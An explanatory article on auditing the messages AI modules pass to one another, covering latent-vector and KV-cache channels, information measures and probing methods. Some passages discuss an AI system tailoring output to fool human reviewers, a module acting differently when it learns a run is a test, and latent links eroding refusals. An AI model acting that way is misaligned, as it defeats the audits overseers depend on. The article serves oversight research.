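# Detecting world-model content in messages passed between AI modules

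## AI modules, the messages between them, and why auditors read them

Many AI systems consist of several models that each do part of a job and pass their results to others. For example, one language model might draft a plan, another criticise it, and a third write the answer. In a robot, a large model may interpret the scene while a small, fast one moves the arms. A module is a component of such a system with its own inputs and outputs, and an agent is a module that chooses actions. A message is anything that one module (the sender) produces and another (the receiver) takes as input, such as an English sentence, a database row, or a block of numbers copied from one model's memory into another's.

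Systems built from language models often use one of two layouts, and *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested both. In the first, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in a chain. In the second, specialists in code, mathematics and science each work on the same question, and a summariser combines their work. Each agent is typically a separate call to a model with its own role instructions, according to the survey *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), so a "maths agent" may be a general model instructed to do maths.

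The messages between modules in such a system may together contain knowledge that no single module has. An auditor who examines the modules one at a time could therefore miss some of what the system can work out about its surroundings.

### Text, structured fields and latent messages

Text is the usual medium. People can read it, and a record of it doubles as a log for finding faults.

Structured messages put information into named fields. They may use JSON, a common notation for labelled data, or a standard such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) or Agent2Agent (A2A), which set rules for how agents communicate with tools and with one another. Field names help an auditor by indicating what each field should contain, but they don't guarantee it. A "notes" field can hold any sentence, and a number in a "priority" field can vary with something the label doesn't mention.

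Latent messages consist of continuous numbers instead of words. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and uses the result to predict the next token. Designers take the numbers for latent messages from three points in this process.

- An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token as it enters the first layer. The word also refers to a single list that represents a whole sentence, document or image.
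- A hidden state is the list for a token after it has passed through a layer. By then it reflects the surrounding text as well as the token itself.
- A key-value cache, or KV cache, holds numbers that every layer has computed for every token so far, so that the model can refer back to earlier text without processing it again. Zou and colleagues describe it as the model's working memory.

Some systems combine latent vectors and text in one message. In *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each agent sends six latent vectors followed by a short text. The training data encourage agents to put explanations and intermediate reasoning in the vectors, and answers and commitments in the text. A person reading only the text would learn what an agent concluded but miss most of the reasoning behind it.

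### How much a message can carry

The standard measure of what a message reveals is mutual information: the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a person is in one of eight rooms, each equally likely, and four of them are upstairs. A truthful message that names the room carries three bits about the person's location. "Upstairs" carries one bit, and a message unrelated to the person's whereabouts carries none. In symbols,

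I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the location X before the message M arrives and H(X | M) is the average uncertainty left afterwards.

Advocates of latent messages often compare the capacity of a token with that of a hidden state. Liu calculates that one token conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits, because the sender picks it from a fixed vocabulary. A single hidden state has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. But capacity is only an upper limit, and Liu warns that a richer representation need not hold more useful information. A list of random numbers can fill the same space and have no mutual information with anyone's location. Text can also carry a lot of information despite the low figure per token. A hundred tokens have a ceiling of about 1,500 bits, and three bits are enough to say which of eight rooms someone is in.

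### Language models that pass numbers to one another

The early design CIPHER changes ordinary practice the least. At each step a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; normally it then picks one and throws the other probabilities away. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, left out the picking. Their sender passes on the average of all the token embeddings, each weighted by its probability:

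e = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_V e_V.

In their illustration, a model writes "9" where the correct digit is "6". The averaged vector still includes some weight on "6", which another model in the debate can take into account. A person can read the exchange by looking up the token nearest to each vector, but the resulting transcript keeps only one token per step and drops the alternatives that the method was meant to preserve.

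Interlat, the system Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, sends hidden states. As the sender writes a plan, the system records the last-layer hidden state behind each token. A small trained adapter rescales the sequence, which then goes into the receiver's input between two marker tokens. Since a plan can run to hundreds of vectors, Du and colleagues also trained a model to produce shorter sequences, of as few as eight vectors, which cut communication time by up to a factor of 24. With these compressed messages, an auditor loses the written plan that matches the full sequence token by token, because the process that generates them never produces words.

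In LatentMAS, a system built by Zou and colleagues, only the final agent writes text. Each agent feeds its last hidden state back into itself as the next input, for up to 80 steps in their experiments. It then passes its KV cache from every layer to the next agent, which places it in front of its own. This used 71 to 84 per cent fewer output tokens than having agents exchange text. The cache covers the sender's instructions and the original question as well as its new latent steps, so the receiver gets everything the sender had to work with, whether or not the task requires it. Zou and colleagues count this completeness as a merit, but in a system that relies on dividing knowledge between modules, it would give the receiver information it was not meant to have.

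LatentMAS needs no extra training because a cache fits directly into another copy of the same model. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) joined models from different families. Both models process the same input. A trained network, the fuser, compares their caches layer by layer and computes a correction to the receiving model's cache. A learned gate for each layer controls whether the correction is added. The two models stay unchanged. With one pair of small models, answering a question took 445 milliseconds, compared with 1,596 when the sending model had to write out its analysis.

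A preliminary experiment in the same work bears more directly on auditing. Fu and colleagues placed worked examples before a test question and had a model process the whole text. They then deleted the examples' part of the cache and kept only the question's. The model answered 62.3 per cent of questions correctly, against 58.4 per cent when it had never processed the examples and 63.4 per cent when it kept their cache. Most of the benefit survived the deletion because the question's cache contained some information from the examples. An auditor therefore cannot tell what a piece of cache contains from the words it corresponds to.

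Liu sorts eighteen methods of this kind by what the sender exposes, which parts of the sender are matched to which parts of the receiver, and how the receiver blends the numbers in. The survey also separates latent messages meant to improve collaboration from caches that engineers reuse only to save computation. That distinction helps in judging performance claims, but it gives an auditor little reassurance, because a cache that one module reuses for speed is still an input from another module.

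The value of these channels depends on the setting. Liu's case for them is strongest where two agents work closely together, speed matters and no user needs to see the exchange. Moving numbers also takes time, so the channels are faster only if they save more time on reading and writing than they add through transfer and conversion. Where people must review the exchange, Liu prefers text or a hybrid. Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, observe that conventional inspection, filtering and content moderation don't work on cache transfers. Those tools need text, which the transfers don't contain.

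### A latent vector inside a robot

Robot builders began using latent messages because large models that process images and language are too slow to control a hand directly. Helix, which the robotics company Figure announced in February 2025, divides the work between a vision-language model called System 2 and a faster controller called System 1. According to Figure's *Helix*, System 2 condenses the task into a latent vector, which System 1 receives along with features from the camera images. System 1 then sets the positions of the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second.

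The successor, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, keeps this arrangement and adds a layer. System 2 still produces latent goals for System 1, which now sets targets for the joints of the whole body, and a new System 0 tracks those targets about a thousand times a second. System 2 can now specify "Walk to the dishwasher and open it", which depends on more of the room than the earlier example, "Pick up the ketchup". The wiring diagram doesn't show how much information about the room is in the vector and how much System 1 gets from its own cameras.

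Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* uses a similar design, pairing a model that reasons about physical spaces with one that turns images and language into movement. It describes the two as specialists that operate as one system. *Fast-in-Slow* argues that separating the modules keeps the action module from making full use of the larger model's knowledge, and proposes to unify them. If designers follow that advice, some of the messages an auditor could have intercepted will become internal computation.

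### When every part is narrow

Giving each module a limited job is a good reason to call a modular system safe if the modules are isolated, but a weaker one if they exchange messages. Suppose one module processes only camera images, another reads only calendars, and a third only schedules deliveries. If the camera module reports which corridors are busy and the calendar module reports when meetings end, the delivery module can combine the two and predict where a particular employee will be at ten o'clock. The system can track staff, though no module was given that task, because the messages supply world-model content. This is information about the state of something outside the message, or about how that state changes, in a form that supports prediction.

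The nearest experimental evidence concerns a different property, the refusal of harmful requests. In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) connected safety-trained language models in three layouts, first through text and then through small trained links that carry hidden states. They trained the links only on harmless tasks and did not change the models. On a scale from 0 to 100, average compliance with harmful requests rose from 4.4 with text to 31.1 with the links in a two-agent system, from 3.2 to 31.7 in a chain, and from 12.5 to 20.8 in a system where two experts fed a summariser.

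The first word of the reply was part of the cause. In the two-agent system, the receiver's probability of opening with a refusal was 0.84 when the message was text and 0.29 when it came through the trained link. Forcing the reply to begin with "Sorry" reduced compliance from 31.1 to 1.6. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that training on harmless tasks rewarded the links for getting answers out of the receiver but not for preserving refusals.

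These were small models, with one to eight billion parameters, and the experiment did not test whether narrow modules pool their knowledge. But it showed that a safety property developers establish for each model separately can fail when the models are combined, even when nobody has altered a model or intended harm. An argument that relies on the modules being narrow needs the same scrutiny, because it also uses tests of the parts to support a claim about the whole.

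### Knowledge of the world, of people and of the system itself

The subject of a message matters as much as the amount of information it holds. A module with a model of the physical or digital world can predict the effects of its actions. This makes the module useful, but it also lets it pursue a goal in ways the designers never considered. A warehouse planner that receives only shelf positions has few such options, but it would have more if it also received the state of the locks and cameras.

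Models of people raise a further difficulty, which Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They start from the gap between what people want on reflection and what they approve of with limited time and information. Suppose an advanced AI system designs a city's transit network, and human reviewers find the design convincing. If the system has no model of humans, it had no special means of making the design look good to them, so their approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If the system does model humans, it may have tailored the design to the reviewers' judgement at the expense of how well the network would run. In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, modelling humans increases the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them,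 which makes the audit less independent.

Their second concern is that software has bugs, and a faulty system with detailed knowledge of human preferences can go wrong in worse ways than one with knowledge only of puzzles. A good psychological model also makes manipulation easier, since it helps predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. They also mention two more speculative risks: a detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system built to predict agents might produce agent-like subsystems, though they think the latter adds little risk.

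Kumar and Garrabrant do not present the case as decisive, and there are several objections to it. Developers usually specify useful work by reference to what people want, which is hard to do without modelling people. Even abstract puzzles contain traces of their designers. A strict ban on human models could also rule out a valuable safeguard, because people who supervise and correct a system's reasoning teach it about themselves in the process. Keeping a system completely ignorant of humans therefore looks unrealistic in most cases. A more modest aim is to keep particular knowledge, such as a user's weaknesses or a reviewer's habits, away from particular modules. In a modular system, that aim depends on the messages, because even if developers train a planner on data that contains no humans, another module can send it a description of the user.

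Knowledge of the system itself deserves separate attention because it can undermine testing. A module that is told about its role, its permissions or the checks on its output could use this information to behave differently under observation. Much of this information is harmless, and modules need some of it to coordinate. For example, a solver has to be told that a critic will review its work. The problem arises when a message also indicates whether the current run is a test or which outputs the reviewer samples.

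For any of these subjects, an auditor can put five questions to the messages.

1. Is the content stated, so that a person or a monitoring model can read it in the words or fields?
2. Is it decodable, so that a small trained model can recover it from the message even though nothing states it?
3. Is it used, so that the receiver behaves differently when that part of the message changes?
4. Is it encoded in ordinary wording, so that a reader with the right convention gets more from the message than a reader without it?
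5. Is it spread over several messages, so that each one reveals nothing and the set reveals a good deal?

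## What it takes for a message to contain part of a world model

Researchers use "world model" in several senses, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that it still lacks a precise definition. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the term usually means a component that predicts the result of each action. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often mean something weaker, such as a pattern of internal numbers that matches the pieces on a game board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets out testable criteria for this weaker sense, and an auditor can adapt them to messages.

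Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera films a living room, and a network turns the images into motor commands. Partway through, the network's internal state may correspond to a simplified picture of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The state contains a world model if a simple function g can recover that picture from it:

g(z) = φ(w).

Here w is the condition of the real room, z is the network's internal state when the room is in that condition, and φ(w) is the position on the floor plan. The match only has to be approximate. Researchers must choose the type of g in advance, because a complicated enough function could do the interesting computation itself. A common choice is a weighted sum of the numbers in z. φ must also be simple, which in practice often means a person can apply it, for instance by marking the robot's position on a plan.

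Li and colleagues add conditions that exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function recovers the same picture from the network's input. It is "emergent" if no simple function recovers it from the output, which rules out networks whose task is to report the robot's position. It is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it. Their example of causality is a neuron that tracks whether the writer is pleased, in a network that predicts the next character in Amazon reviews. The network wrote negative text when experimenters held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. A world model can also be "local", meaning that it works only in some situations, and Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems have only local world models.

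### From an internal state to a message

In the adapted definition, the message replaces z, with the sender before it and the receiver after it. The equation stays the same, but the extra conditions serve a different purpose.

An auditor shouldn't require the world model to be learned, that is, computed by the network rather than copied from its input. If a camera module forwards its photographs unchanged, the receiver can still find the furniture in them. Comparing the message with the sender's input does help to trace where the content came from. An auditor shouldn't require emergence either, because a module that reports the robot's position sends world-model content whether or not it was asked to. Checking for emergence is still useful for picking out content that the task didn't call for.

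Whether a message's content has a causal effect depends on who receives it, so any causal claim must be about a specific receiver. Inside a network, only the later layers read the internal state, but a system can log a message, forward it, or give it to a module added later. A position that one receiver ignores may therefore matter to another.

An auditor also can't judge a message on its own. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, observes that a message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. Suppose a module sends the word "blue". The auditor can't tell what that reveals without comparing a few hundred messages and finding that the module sends "blue" when the loading dock is occupied and "green" when it is free.

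An exact definition therefore has to name a declared variable, a class of readers and a range of situations. A message contains world-model content about the variable if the best reader in the class predicts the variable better with the message than without it, in situations from that range that were not used to build the reader. The variable can concern the future, but it must concern something outside the message, so the message's own word count doesn't qualify.

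### Facts, states and rules of change

"The forklift is at dock 3" gives a single fact, which is the value of one variable at one time. A state description gives several values together. From the positions of every forklift and pallet, a receiver can work out relations that the sender never listed, such as which forklift is nearest to a given pallet. A model of change links one state to the next, as in "a dock stays locked for ten minutes after each delivery". Its general form is

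P(s′ | s, a),

the probability of each next state s′ given the present state s and an action a.

To test for a model of change, an auditor should ask about starting states that appear in none of the messages, because a list of past cases could answer questions about states that do appear. Li and colleagues make the related point that a program could predict the next board in noughts and crosses perfectly from a lookup table, but calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful.

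Their own criteria cover states but not the effects of actions, which they leave to future work. An audit needs both, since a planner chooses actions by their effects. The definition above allows for both, because an auditor can declare a variable such as "the forklift's position one minute after it turns left".

Successive readings of a single quantity can together contain a system's full state. Floris Takens's reconstruction theorem shows that if the state of a smooth, deterministic system takes n numbers to describe, then under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity are enough to reconstruct the state, up to a smooth distortion. A pendulum's state consists of an angle and a speed, so five readings can be enough. Li and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason not to credit a network with a world model that its input already contained. The theorem also gives auditors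 a reason to take a stream of narrow readings seriously.

### Variables about the world, people and the system

The declared variable can belong to any of three classes.

- World variables describe physical or digital surroundings. Examples are whether a door is locked and how many pallets are on a shelf.
- Human-related variables describe people. Examples are a user's age and whether the writer of a review is pleased.
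- Self-related variables describe the AI system, including any of its modules. Examples are the sender's own role and whether the current run is a test.

Self-related variables still concern something outside the message, because a message about the planner's permissions is separate from the planner. The classes also overlap. For example, "The reviewer checks one output in ten" describes both a person's habit and a safeguard on the system, so an auditor should look for such a variable under both headings.

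### Correlation, use and error

The definition bases content on prediction. Philosophers disagree about whether prediction is enough for a signal to have content, or whether a receiver must also use the signal.

Fred Dretske gave a strict version of the view that correlation is enough. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) takes a signal's content to be the condition at its source on which the signal lawfully depends. His formal definition, which The Informational Turn quotes in *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, requires that the signal and the receiver's background knowledge together make the condition certain, when the background knowledge alone would not. By this standard, a message that is right about a locked door nine times in ten doesn't carry the information that the door is locked. Patrick Suppes's central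 objection in *Probability and information* was that Dretske was wrong to require certainty.

In a draft of his book *Signals*, Brian Skyrms (2008) dropped the demand and measured information by how far a signal changes probabilities. The content of a signal is then a list with one entry for each possible state. Each entry is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the state's probability after the signal to its probability before. In the earlier example of eight equally likely rooms, four of them upstairs, the message "upstairs" doubles the probability of each upstairs room from 1/8 to 1/4, so each gets an entry of 1. Each downstairs room gets minus infinity because the message rules it out.

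Skyrms distinguishes a message's information about the state the sender observed from its information about what the receiver will do. A message can carry the maximum of both even if the receiver always does the wrong thing. For example, a delivery robot might go to room 2 whenever the message is "room 1" and to room 1 whenever it is "room 2". Anyone who sees the message can tell which room is correct and which room the robot will go to.

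Two criticisms of Skyrms's account of signals matter for auditing. *Signals that make a difference* argues that his measure captures the information a signal carries but not how information flows through a network, which requires a causal measure. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, argues that the account has trouble with misrepresentation. If a signal's content is whatever it correlates with, an alarm that often sounds for no reason has the content "fire or no reason", so it can't be false.

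In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) separate informational content from functional content. Informational content is the set of probabilities of different states of the world, given the signal. Functional content depends on which states make it worthwhile for sender and receiver to keep using the signal as they do. When a vervet monkey gives a certain call, the others run for the trees. The practice persists because it helps when there is a snake, so the call has the functional content "Snake!" even if most calls are false alarms.

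Their deception case shows that a signal's informational and functional content can differ. High-quality males always give a display that reduces the sender's payoff, and low-quality males sometimes give it. With the payoffs that Shea and colleagues chose, a male who gives the display is equally likely to be either type, so its informational content rules out neither. The female gains by mating only if the male is high-quality, and that gain keeps the practice going. The functional content is therefore "high quality", which is false whenever a low-quality male gives the display. Only low-quality males send the other signal, which reduces their payoff little or not at all. It has informational content because it identifies them perfectly, but it has no functional content because females always reject them and neither side does better than it would without signals.

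A signal has functional content only if a selection process has stabilised how both the sender and the receiver use it. Modules trained together for a shared reward may meet this condition, but two newly connected off-the-shelf language models have no such history. This makes functional content hard to establish in many of the systems an auditor will examine.

Harding's framework comes closer to a test procedure. It divides a model into an upstream part, which produces internal numbers, and a downstream part, which acts on them, much like a sender and a receiver. The internal numbers represent a property if they meet three criteria:

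1. Information: a probe can predict the property from the numbers, including on inputs that played no part in its training.
2. Use: removing that information, while leaving the numbers otherwise unchanged, makes the system perform worse.
3. Misrepresentation: the numbers can be wrong about the property.

The third criterion, the possibility of misrepresentation, helps explain failures. If a language model labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, one explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb, which requires that the model can represent a word wrongly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) finds a plausible case in a network that judges whether two inputs are the same. The network represents a differing pair as the same, which may help explain why it gives the wrong label. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has an almost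 identical information condition but omits the misrepresentation criterion, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation by themselves explain nothing.

For an audit, correlation is the better standard for deciding what a message contains, and use and error should be reported separately. A user's address in a log is a risk even if the current receiver ignores it. A standard that required use would not count the address as content until some module read it, and one that required a function would miss leaks that nobody designed or benefited from.

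The drawback is that correlations are easy to find. Li and colleagues warn that when an internal state contains many numbers, even a weighted sum of them may pick out some aspect of the world that the network never uses. Testing on new situations guards against coincidences. An auditor also needs to report how much the message improves prediction.

### Usable information

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) replace that ideal reader with a stated class of readers, V. The class might consist of all weighted sums of the numbers in a message, or of one language model with any prompt of up to a hundred words. For a message M and a declared variable X, the usable information is

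I_V(M → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | M).

The two terms on the right are average log losses. A reader assigns a probability to each possible value of X, and its log loss is minus the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability it gave to the true value. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and becomes very large as it approaches 0. H_V(X) is the lowest average loss any reader in the class can achieve without the message, and H_V(X | M) is the lowest with it.

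Take a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a door is locked, with both answers equally likely. Without a message, the best a reader can do is give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. Now suppose a probe reads the message, gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9 each time, and is right 90 per cent of the time. The probe is calibrated, which means that its stated confidence matches its success rate. It loses 0.152 bits when it is right and 3.322 bits when it is wrong, so its average loss is

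0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits.

The probe extracts 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Any class of readers that includes the probe can therefore extract at least this much, and possibly more if another reader in the class does better.

Calibration greatly affects how much information a probe extracts. A probe that is right equally often but always gives its answer a probability of 0.999 has an average loss of 0.998 bits, so it extracts only 0.002 bits. An auditor who reported accuracy alone would rate the two probes the same.

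*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a single-case version of the measure that can be negative. With the calibrated probe, a message scores 0.848 bits if it leads to the right answer and −2.322 bits if it leads to the wrong one. The average over all messages is again 0.531 bits. Usable information can't fall below zero, because Xu and colleagues require every class of readers to include some that ignore the message.

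Encryption shows why the choice of readers matters. Suppose the sender adds random padding to "locked" or "unlocked" and encrypts the result with RSA, a cipher with a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the answer, so the encrypted message still has 1 bit of mutual information with the door's state. A reader with ordinary computing power and no private key can do no better than guess, and gets practically 0 usable bits. The intended receiver has the private key and gets the full bit.

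Decrypting the message thus creates usable information without anyone looking at the door again. Processing data can never increase mutual information in this way. A module in the middle of a chain also creates usable information when it decodes a message or rewrites it more plainly. An auditor with a weak reader might find nothing about the door in the message that enters this module and plenty in the one that leaves it, and wrongly conclude that the module had observed the door itself.

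Usable information can also be easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for long lists of numbers such as latent messages. Xu and colleagues prove that a sample of messages gives a reliable estimate of usable information if the class of readers isn't too complex. For one class of weighted-sum readers, their upper bound on the error halves when the sample size quadruples. A class can be so flexible that it fits chance patterns in the sample, or so simple that it misses a real relationship.

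An auditor may also want to know what a message adds to what the receiver already has. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, which for a receiver with background information K is

I_V(M → X | K) = H_V(X | K) − H_V(X | K, M).

If the receiver's own camera already shows that the door is locked, the message "locked" adds nothing. Background information can also make a message more valuable, as a private key does for an encrypted message.

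### A thermometer, a pointer and a tone of voice

A thermometer reading of "21.4 °C" is a single fact about the world. A warm rock also carries information about temperature, but *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that a thermometer, unlike a rock, has the function of representing temperature. This difference doesn't matter to an audit of what messages reveal, because a reader can learn something about temperature from either.

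The distinction between information and function matters when the thermometer breaks. If it sticks at 21.4, its readings no longer vary with the temperature, and their usable information falls to zero. Judged by its function, each reading still has the content that the room is at 21.4 degrees. That is now usually false, so a heating module that relies on it will make mistakes. A test for information alone would miss this content.

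A working thermometer's readings can also carry information about things other than temperature. A small meeting room warms up when people fill it, so a reader that receives a series of temperatures may be able to tell when a meeting is taking place.

Suppose the message is "record 417", which points to one of 1,024 customer records in a database that both modules can open. If the record numbers are arbitrary, a reader without access to the database learns almost nothing about the customer, but the receiver can look up the customer's age, address and order history. To measure what the receiver gains, an auditor has to treat the database as background information and give the reader the same access.

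A message that points to one of 1,024 equally likely records supplies only ten bits, and the database supplies the rest. But those ten bits can let the receiver use a general database to make a prediction about one person. If the database changes after the sender writes the message, the receiver may retrieve information that the sender never had. A log that keeps only the pointer won't show what the receiver could look up at the time.

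A summary's tone can carry information about nationality. Suppose half of a company's applicants come from each of two countries. A module summarises their applications without mentioning nationality, but its tone is warm for 60 per cent of applicants from one country and 40 per cent of those from the other. A reader that knows this pattern can use the tone to guess an applicant's nationality correctly 60 per cent of the time, so each summary carries 0.029 usable bits about nationality.

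On Dretske's account, the tone doesn't carry the information that an applicant comes from a particular country, since it makes neither country certain. On Skyrms's account, it has content because it shifts the probabilities. It has no functional content unless some benefit to both modules keeps the pattern going. Under the definition used for auditing, the summary contains a little human-related content. If the module wrote a hundred summaries of the same person and the tone varied independently each time, a reader that guessed the country from the most common tone would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

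The wording might also reveal nationality through an ordinary fact, such as the city where the applicant went to school. To measure what the tone adds, the auditor should use the conditional measure with the stated facts as background information.

### A small controller that receives a predictive state

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early agent that we can use to test the definitions on a complete system. The agent had three modules and learned to drive a simulated racing car. A vision module compressed each video frame into 32 numbers. A predictive module kept a running internal state and predicted the next compressed frame from that state, the current frame and the action. A controller used the 32 numbers and the predictive module's state to set the steering, acceleration and brakes.

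Ha and Schmidhuber deliberately kept the controller tiny. It had 867 adjustable numbers, compared with about 4.3 million in the vision module and 422,000 in the predictive module, and it computed each control as a weighted sum of its inputs. They trained the other two modules on 10,000 runs of random driving, without access to the score. The controller learned from the score but was too small to hold a detailed model of the track, so any such knowledge had to arrive in the messages.

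They compared versions of the agent with and without the predictive module's state. An average of 900 counts as solving the task.

| What the controller received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Compressed frame only | 632 ± 251 |
| Compressed frame only, with an extra layer in the controller | 788 ± 141 |
| Compressed frame and predictive state | 906 ± 21 |

Without the predictive state, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. Removing the state also shrinks the controller from 867 adjustable numbers to 99, so the first row of the table doesn't isolate the effect of the message. The version with an extra layer partly addresses this, because it had more computing power than the plain controller but still did worse than the version that received the predictive state.

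The message in this system describes the state and also reflects what is likely to happen next. The rule that links one frame to the next stays in the predictive module. The controller benefits from that rule without containing it. According to Ha and Schmidhuber, the controller doesn't need to simulate possible futures while driving.

A later reimplementation of the agent, reported in an undated blog post also titled *world models*, complicates this account. The agent scored 860 ± 120 with a trained predictive module and 870 ± 120 with one left at its random starting values. The post's explanation is that a single frame doesn't show how fast the car is moving, but even a random network with a running state retains some trace of earlier frames. The scores varied much more than in the original work, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit from training.

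Li and colleagues recommend a similar control for networks, checking whether a simple function can recover the same content from a random transformation of the input. They also point out that a module called a world model by its designers, such as Ha and Schmidhuber's, doesn't necessarily contain one as Li and colleagues define it. The original scores are good evidence that the controller used the message. To show that it used learned predictions rather than just a trace of recent motion, an experimenter also has to run the system with an untrained sender.

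## Content that can be decoded from an embedding

Suppose a warehouse camera module sends a planner 4,000 unlabelled numbers every minute, and an auditor wants to know whether they reveal if the loading dock is occupied. The standard tool is a probe, a small model that learns to predict one declared variable from the message. If the probe succeeds, a simple model can extract the information, but the planner may not use it. To test what the receiving module does with a message, researchers can replace it with the message from another case. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026), this swap lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 46.8 per cent.

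### Building a probe

The auditor first declares the variable and finds labels for it from a source other than the message, such as a weight sensor in the dock floor. The auditor then collects messages, each with the label that was correct when the camera module sent it.

The collected messages have to cover the situations of interest. In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), a probe used an agent's internal features to predict the state of a hidden automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states by fixed rules. The probe's score on the agent's own runs depended both on how well the features tracked the state and on how far the agent's habits kept the automaton in a few states, so the experimenters ran a separate probe on random play. Similarly, messages from a warehouse's quiet hours are a poor guide to its busy hours.

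The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the message m by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(occupied | m) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + b)).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. When a message contains thousands of numbers, each with its own weight, some will match the labels by luck, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights. A small nonlinear probe has an extra layer between the message and the answer, which lets it respond to combinations of numbers, such as whether two of them have the same sign.

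Finally, the auditor tests the probe on messages not used to train it. If one lorry's visit produces fifty messages, and some are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can identify the lorry and output the label it learned for that lorry. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether an agent's run will fail. It keeps all runs of the same task in the same set, and chooses the penalty on large weights without using the test data.

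Accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. If the dock is occupied 92 per cent of the time, a probe that always answers "occupied" is 92 per cent accurate. *When Does Reward Teach State?* uses a measure called recovery, the share of the possible improvement over that constant answer:

recovery = (accuracy − share of the commonest answer) / (1 − share of the commonest answer).

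A probe with 95 per cent accuracy would have a recovery of 0.03/0.08, or 0.375. Another common measure is AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random message from an occupied dock higher than a random message from a free dock. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

### Controls for a misleading score

A probe with many weights can memorise. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task to check for this. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

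The auditor would adapt this to the warehouse by giving each lorry a random label and letting the same lorries appear in training and testing. Suppose a nonlinear probe scores 95 per cent on dock occupancy and 90 per cent on the random labels, while a linear probe scores 93 and 55. The linear probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 38 points, compared with 5 for the nonlinear probe, so it is much better evidence that the messages themselves carry the information.

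A simpler check shuffles the labels among the messages before training. Shuffling removes any real relationship between messages and labels, so a test score clearly above chance points to a fault in the procedure. The agent-failure study used shuffled labels and random noise as negative controls. It also used a positive control, a feature that encodes the outcome, to confirm that the procedure could detect a signal. Another baseline used only the position in the text and the number of turns so far. If long runs fail more often, a probe could do well by measuring length. An auditor needs similar baselines for message length and timing.

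Another control, like the one for the racing agent, replaces the sender with an untrained copy. The gap between the probe's scores on the trained and untrained versions shows how much training contributed. A small gap doesn't remove a privacy concern, because an address that can be decoded from the embedding is exposed whether or not training contributed.

The most demanding control is to test a probe in a setting it wasn't trained on. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes probes that identify whether text belongs to the system's instructions, the user, the model's reasoning, its reply or a tool. The experimenters accepted a probe only if it also worked on real conversations, even though its training data contained none. A probe that worked only on their synthetic examples would probably have learned quirks of those examples.

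New settings can also expose a probe that has learned the wrong variable. *PAIR* (2026) examines probes meant to tell whether an agent's latest step is correct. In ordinary data, correct steps also tend to agree with the text before them, so testing on held-out data of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. *PAIR* used cases where correct steps disagreed with the preceding text and incorrect steps agreed with it, and the signal from hidden states was inverted.

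### Why a positive result is a lower bound

A probe is one reader, and a better reader might extract more. If L is the probe's average log loss on new messages, then

I(X; M) ≥ H(X) − L.

The calibrated probe in the locked-door example therefore shows that the message carries at least 0.531 bits of information about the door, and the true figure could be as high as 1 bit.

A probe's failure does not set an upper bound on how much information a message contains about a variable. Suppose a message consists of two independent numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the dock is occupied exactly when they match. The linear probe with the lowest log loss predicts a 0.5 probability of occupancy for every message, so it extracts no information. A probe that multiplies the two numbers extracts the full bit. For the same reason, erasing everything a linear probe can find may leave the variable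 in the message in a form that a nonlinear probe can decode.

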